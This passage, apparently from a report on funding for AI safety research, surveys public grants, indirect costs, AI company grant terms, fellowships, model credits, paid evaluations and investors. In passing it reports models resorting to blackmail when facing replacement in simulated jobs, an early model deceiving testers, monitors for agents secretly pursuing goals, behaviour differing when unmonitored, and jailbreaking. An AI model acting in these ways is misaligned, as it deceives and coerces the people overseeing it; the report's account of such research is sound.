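OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund could support, and did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. But AISI's handbook for applicants allows each backer to "review and score applications according to their own criteria".

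Both statements can be true, because a backer may have a right to score applications and not use it. The dates also support OpenAI's account. Full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI planned to decide in November, whereas OpenAI announced its grant in February. But OpenAI may have been in talks with AISI well before then, and it did not say in its statement who chose which of the vetted projects its money would fund. If AISI funded projects in the order it had ranked them until the money ran out, OpenAI had no influence over the choice. If OpenAI picked from a list of good proposals, it could have passed over work that was awkward for the company without changing the vetting.

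Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, so the dates provide no such reassurance about them. Under AISI's rules, they could have scored applications, though there is no evidence that either did. AISI could settle the matter by publishing which backer paid for each project and any scores backers gave.

The fund runs one application process, but each winner signs an agreement with the backer or backers that pay for its project. A group with a policy against taking AI company money could therefore check who the other party is before signing. It would also need to ask where that party's money comes from, because Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps to administer OpenAI's contribution.

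Besides company money, the fund's advisers are another possible source of conflicts of interest. AISI has a board of expert advisers to guide the fund's direction and research focus. Besides Kolter, the OpenAI board member, it includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the fund's 60 grants. The grant is for an AI system designed to be honest and to have few goals of its own. None of this shows that an adviser favoured anyone. The panel and selection board assessed the proposals, and AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. The field is so small that most people qualified to advise a fund will know or work with some of its applicants, even if governments provide all the money.

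### The second round that did not open

When ministers announced the first awards in February 2026, they also promised a second round that summer. In March, AISI still stated on its page *Our priority research areas* that the fund was expected to reopen.

By August AISI had changed its mind. It wrote on the fund's main page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason there, and there was no sign of a new call by early December.

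Researchers who had planned around the summer round lost months, including any who had followed AISI's earlier suggestion to revise and resubmit a rejected proposal. The existing grants continue, so this is a milder problem than the collapse of the Future Fund. But it shows that researchers may have to drop a public fund from their plans within half a year of a ministerial announcement, even after a first round in which applicants requested far more money than the fund could give.

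The fund launched in 2025 with £15 million. Transformer noted that this was larger than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the biggest donor in the area, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving later awarded Resolution alone more than four times the total of the fund's first round.

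AISI still expects to run other "academic grant programs" and directs researchers to its *Grants* page for news. Nonprofits may also be eligible, since AISI's earlier Challenge Fund accepted them as well as universities. That fund offered up to £200,000 per project and paid monthly in arrears.

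## Public research grants and what they cost to win

The Alignment Project is closed to new applicants, so researchers who want public money for AI safety have to look mainly to general science budgets, military research and a few small schemes. Universities can apply to nearly all of these. Nonprofits can lead a bid for some of them and otherwise have to join a university's project. In two surveys of scientists, the average grant proposal took between four and seven weeks of researchers' time, and most proposals in such competitions fail.

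### American agencies

NSF used to run a programme just for AI safety. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. According to Cooper (2024), eleven projects shared $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each. NSF has since archived the call.

The closest successor is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA launched in 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. NSF describes the goal as "breakthroughs in AI for national security". The programme covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (keeping an AI system reliable while someone tries to make it fail), all established parts of AI safety research. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI* reports that the specific problems it targets came out of a workshop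 with eight frontier AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from military, intelligence and other agencies.

DARPA originally expected AI Forge projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million. The rules are in *About AI Forge*, a guide by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. A university submits a five-page summary, and the programme's Governing Council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day". The council then picks the winners, and Riverside Research, which administers the programme, negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university.

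Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. A nonprofit such as Redwood Research could take part only as a university's subcontractor or consultant, and only with Riverside Research's approval. The lead researcher and any co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can join the team, but every non-citizen, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents. These are serious restrictions in a field where one British call drew applicants from 42 countries. But winners should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so a university couldn't easily keep a useful safety tool to itself.

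Each university may submit only one summary per round, so a researcher at a large university may first have to compete with colleagues. DARPA expects to make several awards a year but hasn't said exactly how many. If it made six, and all 129 participating institutions listed by GovSignals applied, fewer than one in twenty would win. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first round as closed and the next round's dates as not yet announced, though calls should open about every six months.

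For most academics, NSF's general computing programme, Future CoRe, is a bigger opportunity. Granted AI's *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026*, a commercial guide, puts its budget at $280 million for 400 to 600 awards. That is more than 25 times the $10.9 million shared by the 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects, but AI safety proposals compete with every other kind of computing research. The maximum award is $1 million over four years, and a typical project gets $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Deadlines fall in September and February, and if the usual pattern holds, the next is 4 February 2027. NSF aims to decide within about six months.

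The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers collaboration instead of grants. It runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that work together on ways to measure AI systems. Members, including METR, sign a cooperative research agreement, under which a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment but cannot pay its partners. Foreign organisations can join, but individuals can't.

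### Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia

The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, mostly funds consortia. At least three organisations from three different countries must normally apply together, and British organisations count. Finding partners and writing the proposal takes several months, and a decision can take up to a year. The European Commission pays part of the grant at the start, so members have less to advance than under a British grant paid in arrears. A small nonprofit will usually do better to join a university-led consortium than to organise its own. Researchers who want to work alone, but have a host institution, can apply to the programme's European Research Council for individual grants of €1.5 million or more over five years.

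The European AI Office, which enforces part of the EU's AI law, buys advice through contracts. METR has one to support the Office's methods for assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Because the Office decides what to buy, these contracts suit organisations that already do the work it wants.

British research councils fund academics at universities and approved research institutes, usually at 80% of a project's full cost, so the university has to find the rest. ARIA instead appoints programme directors, who choose a research goal and then look for people to pursue it. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, for example, aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. This approach may favour applicants whose work fits a director's plan and leave equally good researchers with different approaches nothing to apply for.

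AISI's smaller schemes are quicker. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. AISI aims to shortlist proposals within two to four weeks, allows about two weeks for the full application and decides within another four, so the process should take ten weeks at most. AISI's web page gives no closing date, but its most recent event for applicants was in June 2025, so researchers may want to check that the fund is still open before they write a proposal. An earlier scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, which is now closed, funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt essential systems such as energy and finance.

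Canada and Australia offer outside researchers less funding, because their AI safety budgets go mainly to their own institutes, though Canada funds some outside research through CIFAR, a research charity. Otherwise, academics there apply to the ordinary research councils, where safety proposals compete with all others, as they do at NSF.

### Why agencies pay institutions

When a professor wins a grant, the agency usually pays the university, which employs the staff, keeps the accounts, answers to auditors and can repay the money if something goes wrong. If the professor moves, the university normally has to agree before the grant can move too. Universities also have a say in what their staff apply for. Every AI Forge submission needs a letter of endorsement from the university's administration. When DARPA first asked what research universities could do, it did not accept replies from individual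 academics, according to CU Boulder's notice to its faculty, *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*.

Many AI safety researchers work outside universities, and some have no employer. They can get public money through a university, which can give them a visiting post or pay them as consultants on a professor's grant. They can also use a fiscal host, or fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that accepts a grant for someone else's project, handles payroll and reports, and keeps a percentage of the money. The host takes on risk because it has to pass the funder's financial checks and may have to cover months of costs before the funder pays. A host cannot help with a programme like AI Forge, which accepts only universities as lead applicants.

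Universities also award their own seed grants, which are usually small and let staff collect early results to support a larger application elsewhere. A seed grant might pay for a pilot study on whether a monitoring method works at all. Seed grants involve less paperwork than a federal proposal, but generally only the university's own researchers can apply.

Fellowships pay for a person, often a PhD student, and the money may come from outside the university. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* announced that a company, Mace AI, would pay for a doctoral student at the university to work on interpretability and safety.

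### How indirect costs work

American universities recover rent, administration and other shared costs by adding a percentage to each grant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026), each university negotiates a rate, generally between 30% and 70%, with the government every two to four years. All federal agencies have to accept that rate. A university without one can charge up to 15%.

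The rate applies to salaries, materials, travel and only the first $50,000 of any payment to a partner organisation, but not to equipment, tuition or rent. Suppose a project costs $500,000 before indirect costs: $350,000 for salaries, $20,000 for travel and materials, $30,000 for a student's tuition and $100,000 for a nonprofit partner. The rate then applies to $420,000, which excludes the tuition and half the partner's money. At a rate of 50%, the university receives another $210,000 for indirect costs.

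| Indirect cost rate | Indirect costs of the $500,000 project | Total grant | Research money within a $1.5 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $63,000 | $563,000 | $1.30 million |
| 50% | $210,000 | $710,000 | $1.00 million |
| 70% | $294,000 | $794,000 | $0.88 million |

The last column covers programmes that cap the total grant, as AI Forge did in its first round, and assumes the rate applies to every cost. Under such a cap, a team at a university with a 70% rate has about $420,000 less for research than a team at an institution with a 15% rate.

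In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15% for indirect costs. The Department of Energy, NSF and the Department of Defense followed. Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*, reports that courts consistently blocked the caps. Congress then used its 2026 budget laws to tell NSF and several other agencies to keep using negotiated rates, and a defence law to bar the Pentagon from changing its rates until the department had worked out an alternative with researchers. The government is now running on a stopgap budget until 11 December 2026. Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the negotiated rates should still apply.

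Supporters of a cap argue that it would free money for more projects and push universities to run more efficiently. For the project in the table, cutting the rate from 50% to 15% would save the government $147,000, about a fifth of the grant. But the university would still have to pay for most of its rent and administration, and the Congressional Research Service warns that smaller and public institutions might struggle most to make up the difference. University associations have proposed a compromise, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, universities would charge costs such as facilities and regulatory compliance to specific projects where they could, and show institution-wide costs such as human resources separately. Congressional negotiators thought the idea merited "further consideration", according to a text posted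 by the Association of American Universities. The White House budget office worries that the model might increase payments to large organisations.

That office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has also proposed a rule that would cut indirect costs without changing the rates. Zhang reports that agencies would favour institutions with lower rates when proposals were otherwise equal, and that universities could no longer charge for some expenses. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three university associations, object that agencies would have to approve publication fees and conference attendance in advance. This could be a particular nuisance in AI, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences. But a small nonprofit that charges 15% for indirect costs might gain an advantage over competing universities.

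### How many hours a grant costs

The best evidence on application time comes from outside AI. An Australian survey of 285 researchers who had applied for medical research grants in 2012 found that they spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal. An American survey of 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists who applied for federal grants found that lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal and co-investigators 55, or 171 hours in all. In both surveys, people who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win.

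Researchers spend time on rejected proposals as well as successful ones. To include that time, the table shows the hours per proposal divided by the success rate, with a working day counted as eight hours. The success rate was about 20% in the Australian competition and 7.5% in the Alignment Project's first round.

| Survey | Hours per proposal | Hours per grant if 20% win | Hours per grant if 7.5% win |
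|---|---|---|---|
| American | 171 | 855 | 2,280 |
| Australian | 272 | 1,360 | 3,630 |

At a 20% success rate, each grant costs between five and eight months of full-time work. At 7.5%, it costs more than a year.

Most of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants spent relatively little time applying, because they wrote only a short expression of interest. If that took 20 hours, and the 101 shortlisted teams each spent another 171 hours on a full proposal, the total would be about 555 hours per grant. That is a quarter of what it would have been if all 800 had written full proposals. A short first stage therefore saves researchers far more time than trimming the full proposal.

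If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, 855 hours cost $85,500. That is about 15% of an average Future CoRe award, but more than the smallest Challenge Fund grant (about $67,000). Small public grants make sense only if the application is short or the applicant is very likely to win.

These figures are only a rough guide for AI safety. Medical proposals can involve patients and ethics approvals that an experiment on a language model does not need. But a nonprofit that has never applied for public money may take longer than an experienced professor with a university research office. Both surveys predate AI writing tools, which have presumably cut the hours per proposal. If everybody uses the time saved to submit more proposals, success rates will fall and the hours per grant may not change much.

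Philanthropists sometimes decide whether to fund a project from a two-page application. A researcher who can get money that way has little financial reason to spend a month on a government application. But a public grant reduces dependence on one donor, and some people argue that early applicants also influence what kinds of research officials favor.

### Fitting a proposal to an agency

An agency can fund only work within its remit, so applicants describe the same research differently to different agencies. A group studying whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it could present the work to NSF as basic research on how well tests of a machine learning system predict its later behaviour. The group could propose the same experiments to AI Forge as a way to check that a model used by intelligence analysts stays within set limits.

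Much AI safety research could fit within AI Forge. Its work on AI control is meant partly to lay the groundwork for what NSF calls "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", and many AI safety researchers would describe their own aim similarly.

Reframing a proposal becomes mission drift when it changes the work. The group might agree to test a logistics model for the army instead of the most capable general model, or to measure how much operators trust the system instead of whether it deceives them. Such changes show up more reliably in the proposal's budget and milestones than in its introduction. A useful test is whether the group would run the same experiments if the money came with no conditions.

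AI Forge projects last 12 months, and officials revise the list of research problems every six. This adds to the pressure on a group that wants a second project, which may have to follow the new list. Researchers who think that military competition makes AI more dangerous might also reasonably refuse the money because of the programme's stated purpose, even if the experiments were exactly right. DARPA (2026) wants American "AI dominance" to rest on secure and reliable systems, and DARPA's *AI Forge* tells frontier AI companies that taking part can "expand national security credibility".

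Agencies can also steer researchers without opening a new programme. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* encourages proposals that support the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, but asks researchers to submit them to existing calls. This gives applicants a reason to emphasise what AI can do for science, although they can still propose safety work.

Sometimes only a funder's vocabulary changes. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF's page on its AI research, *Super Intelligence*, now uses it for work going back to the 1960s. The page's link to funding opportunities still searches for "artificial intelligence". The change is mostly harmless, but AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so applicants will need to make clear which meaning they intend.

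### When governments change their minds

In spring 2025, NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Other agencies made similar cuts, and researchers and universities sued.

Some grant recipients have got their money back. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about two agencies' attempts to cancel grants at the University of California, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports. That left in place orders to restore roughly $1 billion, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). The Court did not rule on whether the cancellations were lawful, so other universities can't rely on its decision as a precedent.

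In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts decided that the administration could not use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them (Law360, *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*). In August an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). A recipient can therefore win in court and still be short of money. A university may survive a year without the payments, but a nonprofit with three months of reserves probably won't.

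These disputes were mostly about diversity, the environment and infrastructure. They show that the US government can stop paying for research it has already approved, which is a risk for every recipient. But they aren't evidence that the government is hostile to AI safety, and the administration's AI Action Plan lists interpretability, control and robustness as priorities.

In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium and widened the group's aims to include AI innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of a wider move away from safety under President Trump. The consortium's work has changed less than its name. NIST cancelled nothing, and the consortium still plans to work on testing AI systems and has restarted its group on chemical and biological security.

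Existing members had to sign an amended agreement with a stricter condition. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe the consortium publicly only in a set paragraph, which mentions "innovative and secure development" of AI but not safety. They may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The rules in the FAQs cover publicity about the consortium, not members' separate research. Still, an evaluator in the consortium would have to ask NIST before criticising the consortium's work in a newspaper, even though NIST pays it nothing.

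OMB's proposed rule on grants would change the risk more. AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the rule, warns in its campaign page *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that political appointees could override expert reviewers and that agencies could end grants when their priorities changed. NSF began to write similar terms into its own rules before OMB had finished, then dropped them in October 2026 after receiving more than 3,200 comments. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) adds that NSF will reconsider once OMB issues its final version, so this may be only a pause. AIBS reports that other agencies are still going ahead with parts of the rule.

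Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule until 11 December 2026, the day the stopgap budget runs out. Quinn (2026) reports in *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule* that Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee in charge of spending, supports extending the block. If Congress lets the block lapse and OMB adopts the rule, new grants could become much easier to cancel. The July ruling suggests that existing grants would keep their old terms, but after the August ruling their recipients could not count on being paid in the meantime.

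## Money from AI companies and investors

AI companies usually ask applicants for less paperwork than governments. For its 2026 safety grants, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, required little more than a one-page summary and the team's CVs. It promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline, according to its *Safety Research Grants*.

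The drawback is that the company paying for the research often makes the product under study. How much this matters depends largely on the terms of the agreement, which vary widely. Anthropic has promised not to veto findings from one of its grant programmes, whereas Thinking Machines requires its written approval before researchers publish almost anything its grants have supported.

### The AI Safety Fund

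Companies can weaken their connection to the researchers they support by paying into a pooled fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the total as more than $10 million and also lists four philanthropic contributors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. It doesn't break the total down, so the companies' share is unclear.

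The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The fund's advisory committee consisted of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies, according to AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024).

In April 2024, Meridian announced the first round of grants in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* and invited researchers to take part. The round would fund only research on models already deployed. This avoided having to give outsiders access to unreleased systems, but grantees could find a fault only after the public had started using the model.

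The second round was open to anyone, including academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity request for proposals, *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year, and its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents offered up to $500,000. Both documents stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of those funders would not rule out a grant. Applicants could read the grant agreement before applying, and had to confirm that they could sign it.

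The AI Safety Fund was run by a separate nonprofit, Meridian, until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, then took over the fund. Applicants had sent in their proposals in January, before the change, and the winners became public in December, after it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" without specifying who made the final decisions. The change removed one of the main reasons to believe that companies couldn't influence the awards, though it doesn't prove that they did.

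The fund chose the 11 grantees in its December 2025 cohort from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own. The University of Illinois is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The fund therefore doesn't seem to have avoided tests whose results companies might well dislike.

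But the fund is too small to replace a major donor. Redwood Research's 2025 grant from Coefficient Giving was about seven times the total awarded to the whole cohort. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent problems. This will probably suit a team building a specific tool better than one that needs several years of general support.

### Grants from single companies

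OpenAI's best-known grant programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, began in December 2023. The company and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

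The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2% for the OpenAI grant. The rate in the Alignment Project's first round was higher, at 7.5%.

The grants were part of the work of OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company broke up in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a New Yorker investigation, which also found that OpenAI's tax filings had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities. Oxford announced its grant six months after the team was broken up, so OpenAI evidently kept at least some of its promises. But recipients who hoped for a second grant had lost the people at OpenAI most likely to argue for one. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic, which now quotes him in the advertisement for its own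 fellowship.

UK AISI reports that OpenAI has since put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project. However, OpenAI's recent grant calls have mostly been about how chatbots affect their users. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications. If the average award was $100,000, at most one in 50 applications succeeded.

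OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), a larger call that followed in September, offered $5 million, with up to $1 million for each project. A panel of OpenAI's experts and advisers judged the proposals. Projects should produce trustworthy findings whether or not those findings favour AI companies, but they should also complement OpenAI's internal research agenda, and these two criteria could conflict. The panel could also give preference to research on OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT.

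Recipients must send OpenAI an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report when they finish, so OpenAI learns the results before the public does. OpenAI encourages recipients to publish but doesn't require it, so a researcher who doesn't want to embarrass a funder can leave the work unpublished.

OpenAI limits indirect costs, such as rent and administration, to 10% of each grant, or $100,000 of a $1 million grant. A university that charges 50% on all research costs would charge $450,000 on the remaining $900,000, so it would have to find the other $350,000 elsewhere or accept the loss.

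Anthropic announced its own $5 million programme in August 2026, for tests of how AI models affect users' wellbeing. The terms are better for independence. According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, grantees must disclose the funding in everything they produce, and every test must be open source. Grants will typically be $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the money will support three to ten teams.

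Anthropic still influences the research through its guidance on what makes a good test. For example, it wants researchers to penalise models for refusing too much as well as for complying too readily. This is sensible because a model that refuses to discuss grief could do harm. But excessive refusals also annoy paying customers, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want them measured.

Google DeepMind's main funding call of 2026 is closer to traditional AI safety research. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million, offered jointly with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charitable arm, for work on what happens when large numbers of AI agents built by different organisations interact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, grants of up to $1 million last one or two years, and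 Schmidt Sciences runs the grant process. Schmidt Sciences' role reduces Google's control over the awards, but the funders chose the subject, drawing on three of their own papers, including one from Google DeepMind. Researchers who think that single models pose the greater danger would have to seek funding elsewhere.

Microsoft and Meta also support outside research, mainly through university partnerships, grants and residencies, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

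### Fellowships

A company that funds a fellowship often gets a chance to recruit the fellow. The Anthropic Fellows programme lasts four months and provides a stipend, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a mentor from the company. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time.

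Anthropic's mentors propose projects, which fellows choose among and help shape. Fellows who hope for a job at the company have a reason to avoid annoying it. Even so, some of their best-known work is unflattering to Anthropic. In one project, fellows tested 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic, in simulated office jobs and found that some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic now advertises that study. A company that markets itself as safety-focused may welcome evidence that AI is dangerous more readily than evidence that its own safety work is poor.

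OpenAI (2026) started a similar fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing power and mentoring, and must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can study only what OpenAI lets outsiders use.

### Credits and access to models

Many companies give researchers credits that can be spent only on the company's own service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning AI models (training an existing model further on new data). The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One suggested topic is whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

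Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers own their results, and anything they publish must be free for others to reuse. The company gets a permanent licence to use the work, including to train its own models. The company pays no indirect costs, and unused credits expire after a year.

The most worrying clause requires researchers to get the company's written approval before they publish any work that mentions the company or uses its services or materials. Since the grant consists entirely of credits for the company's service, this covers nearly every result. The terms set no deadline for the company to reply and don't limit its reasons for refusing. A researcher who found that the safeguards on the company's model were easy to remove would need the company's permission to publish the finding.

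There is no sign that Thinking Machines has ever blocked a paper, and its lawyers may have mainly wanted to protect trade secrets. A university can also negotiate a separate agreement that would override the standard terms, and applicants would be wise to try.

Other credit schemes are much smaller. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* gives the usual award as $1,000, which would last two days at the rate Anthropic funds its fellows' computing. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year.

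Free access to a model can make a researcher dependent on the company that provides it. A group with free access writes its software for that model and publishes results that it will later want to check or extend. If the company withdraws the free credits, the group can pay the normal price and continue, but if the company suspends the group's account, the work stops. A group testing an unreleased model cannot buy access elsewhere. Anthropic reserves such models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". An evaluator in one of these partnerships needs Anthropic far more than Anthropic needs any particular evaluator. Both sides know this, so the evaluator might soften a report without being threatened.

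People who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, risk suspension because their work looks like misuse. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake. Anthropic runs a bounty programme that rewards people for finding jailbreaks. It doesn't exempt participants in its credit scheme from its usage policy, but people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. This gives researchers a practical reason to make friends at the company, and Gyges objected to such friendships in METR's case.

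Open-weight models are a partial solution. Once researchers have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, and other groups can repeat the experiments. But most frontier AI companies don't release their best models this way.

Most of the 2026 programmes have now closed, as the table shows.

| Programme | What a recipient gets | Who runs the selection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
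| OpenAI, teen development | Up to $1 million | OpenAI | Closed 6 October |
| Anthropic, wellbeing | Typically $500,000 to $1.5 million | Anthropic | Closed 21 September |
| Google DeepMind and others, multi-agent safety | Up to $1 million | Schmidt Sciences | Closed 8 August |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing and a mentor | OpenAI | Closed 3 May |
| Anthropic Fellows | Stipend, a mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing | Anthropic | Rolling; deadline for the January cohort has passed |
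| Thinking Machines, safety research | Up to $50,000 in credits | Thinking Machines Lab | Closed 25 September |
| Anthropic, researcher access | Usually $1,000 in credits | Anthropic | Open; next review on 7 December |
| OpenAI, researcher access | Up to $1,000 in credits | OpenAI | Open; reviews every three months |

### Paid evaluations

Some evaluators charge AI companies for their work. This gives them income that doesn't depend on donors, and often gives them better access to models. It also means they are judging their own customers' products.

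Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, is among the best-known evaluators that work with AI companies. It advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people so often in tests. Anthropic changed the model before release and included Apollo's advice in the system card, the safety report published with the model in May 2025. This shows that a company will sometimes publish an outside evaluator's unwelcome finding. But Anthropic published this one in its own report, when it could describe the problem as largely fixed. The case is harder when an evaluator finds a serious fault the week before a launch and the company has no time to correct it.

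In that case, a lot depends on the contract. Four clauses matter most, and each can favour either side.

| Clause | Terms that favour the company | Terms that protect the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company chooses the tests and the version of the model | The evaluator chooses the tests and learns how the version differs from the one for release |
| Publication | The evaluator needs permission to publish | The evaluator may publish after an agreed date |
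| Review before release | The company has unlimited time and can ask for any change | The company has a fixed period and can remove only trade secrets and dangerous details |
| Termination | The company can cancel at any time and keep the results confidential | The company pays for finished work, and the right to publish survives |

These clauses work only in combination. A right to publish does little good if the company can cancel the contract on the day it sees the draft and then insist on confidentiality, or if it has chosen tests that the model will pass. A contract can even restrict what an evaluator discloses about its funding, as Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI for the FrontierMath benchmark did.

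The clause on scope is the easiest for an outsider to overlook. Suppose an evaluator has a week to test a model and reports finding no dangerous behaviour. The report could be honest, but readers would need to know whether the evaluator had the final version, whether the safeguards were on, and which tests it would have run with another month. An evaluator could insist on the right to publish those details even if some of its results must stay secret.

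A contract clause can't force a company to hire the same evaluator again. If three companies each provide a third of an evaluator's income, one of them could drop the evaluator over a single critical report, and the evaluator could then have to lay off a third of its staff. The evaluator can reduce this risk by building up reserves and finding more clients, though there are only a few frontier AI companies. Long contracts would also help, as would a pooled fund that chose evaluators on the companies' behalf.

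### Investors

Other AI safety groups raise money by selling shares. Theorem changed from a nonprofit to a start-up, while the interpretability firm Goodfire began as a company. A company can raise more money at once than most grants provide, and it can offer shares to engineers who might otherwise join a frontier AI company. It can also test whether customers will pay for its tools. If they do, that is some evidence that the tools are useful.

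Investors usually get rights in return for their money. They may ask for a seat on the board, regular financial information, and a veto over major decisions such as the sale of the company. Most also want their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. If investors pay $50 million for 20% of a company on these terms, and a buyer later buys the whole company for $60 million, the investors take $50 million and everybody else shares $10 million. If the buyer pays $250 million, the investors still get $50 million and everybody else shares $200 million.

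Founders therefore gain little from a small success and have a strong reason to pursue a large market. A company that makes tools for detecting deception in AI models might find that banks will pay much more for tools that make chatbots more accurate. It can then drift from its mission by hiring for the product that sells, even if no investor forbids the work on deception. A government call can cause the same kind of mission drift. The company may also keep its best methods secret, so other safety researchers can't use or check them.

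A safety group's investors can have close ties to the companies whose models it might study. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, led Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025, and Anthropic also took part. Anthropic may have just wanted better interpretability tools, and its investment isn't evidence that it controls what Goodfire publishes. But if Goodfire compared the hidden flaws of Anthropic's models with those of a rival's, readers would want to know about the investment.

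Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives managers some legal protection if they turn down profitable work that conflicts with the purpose. The public gets much less protection, because only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty.

### FAR.AI's mix of funders

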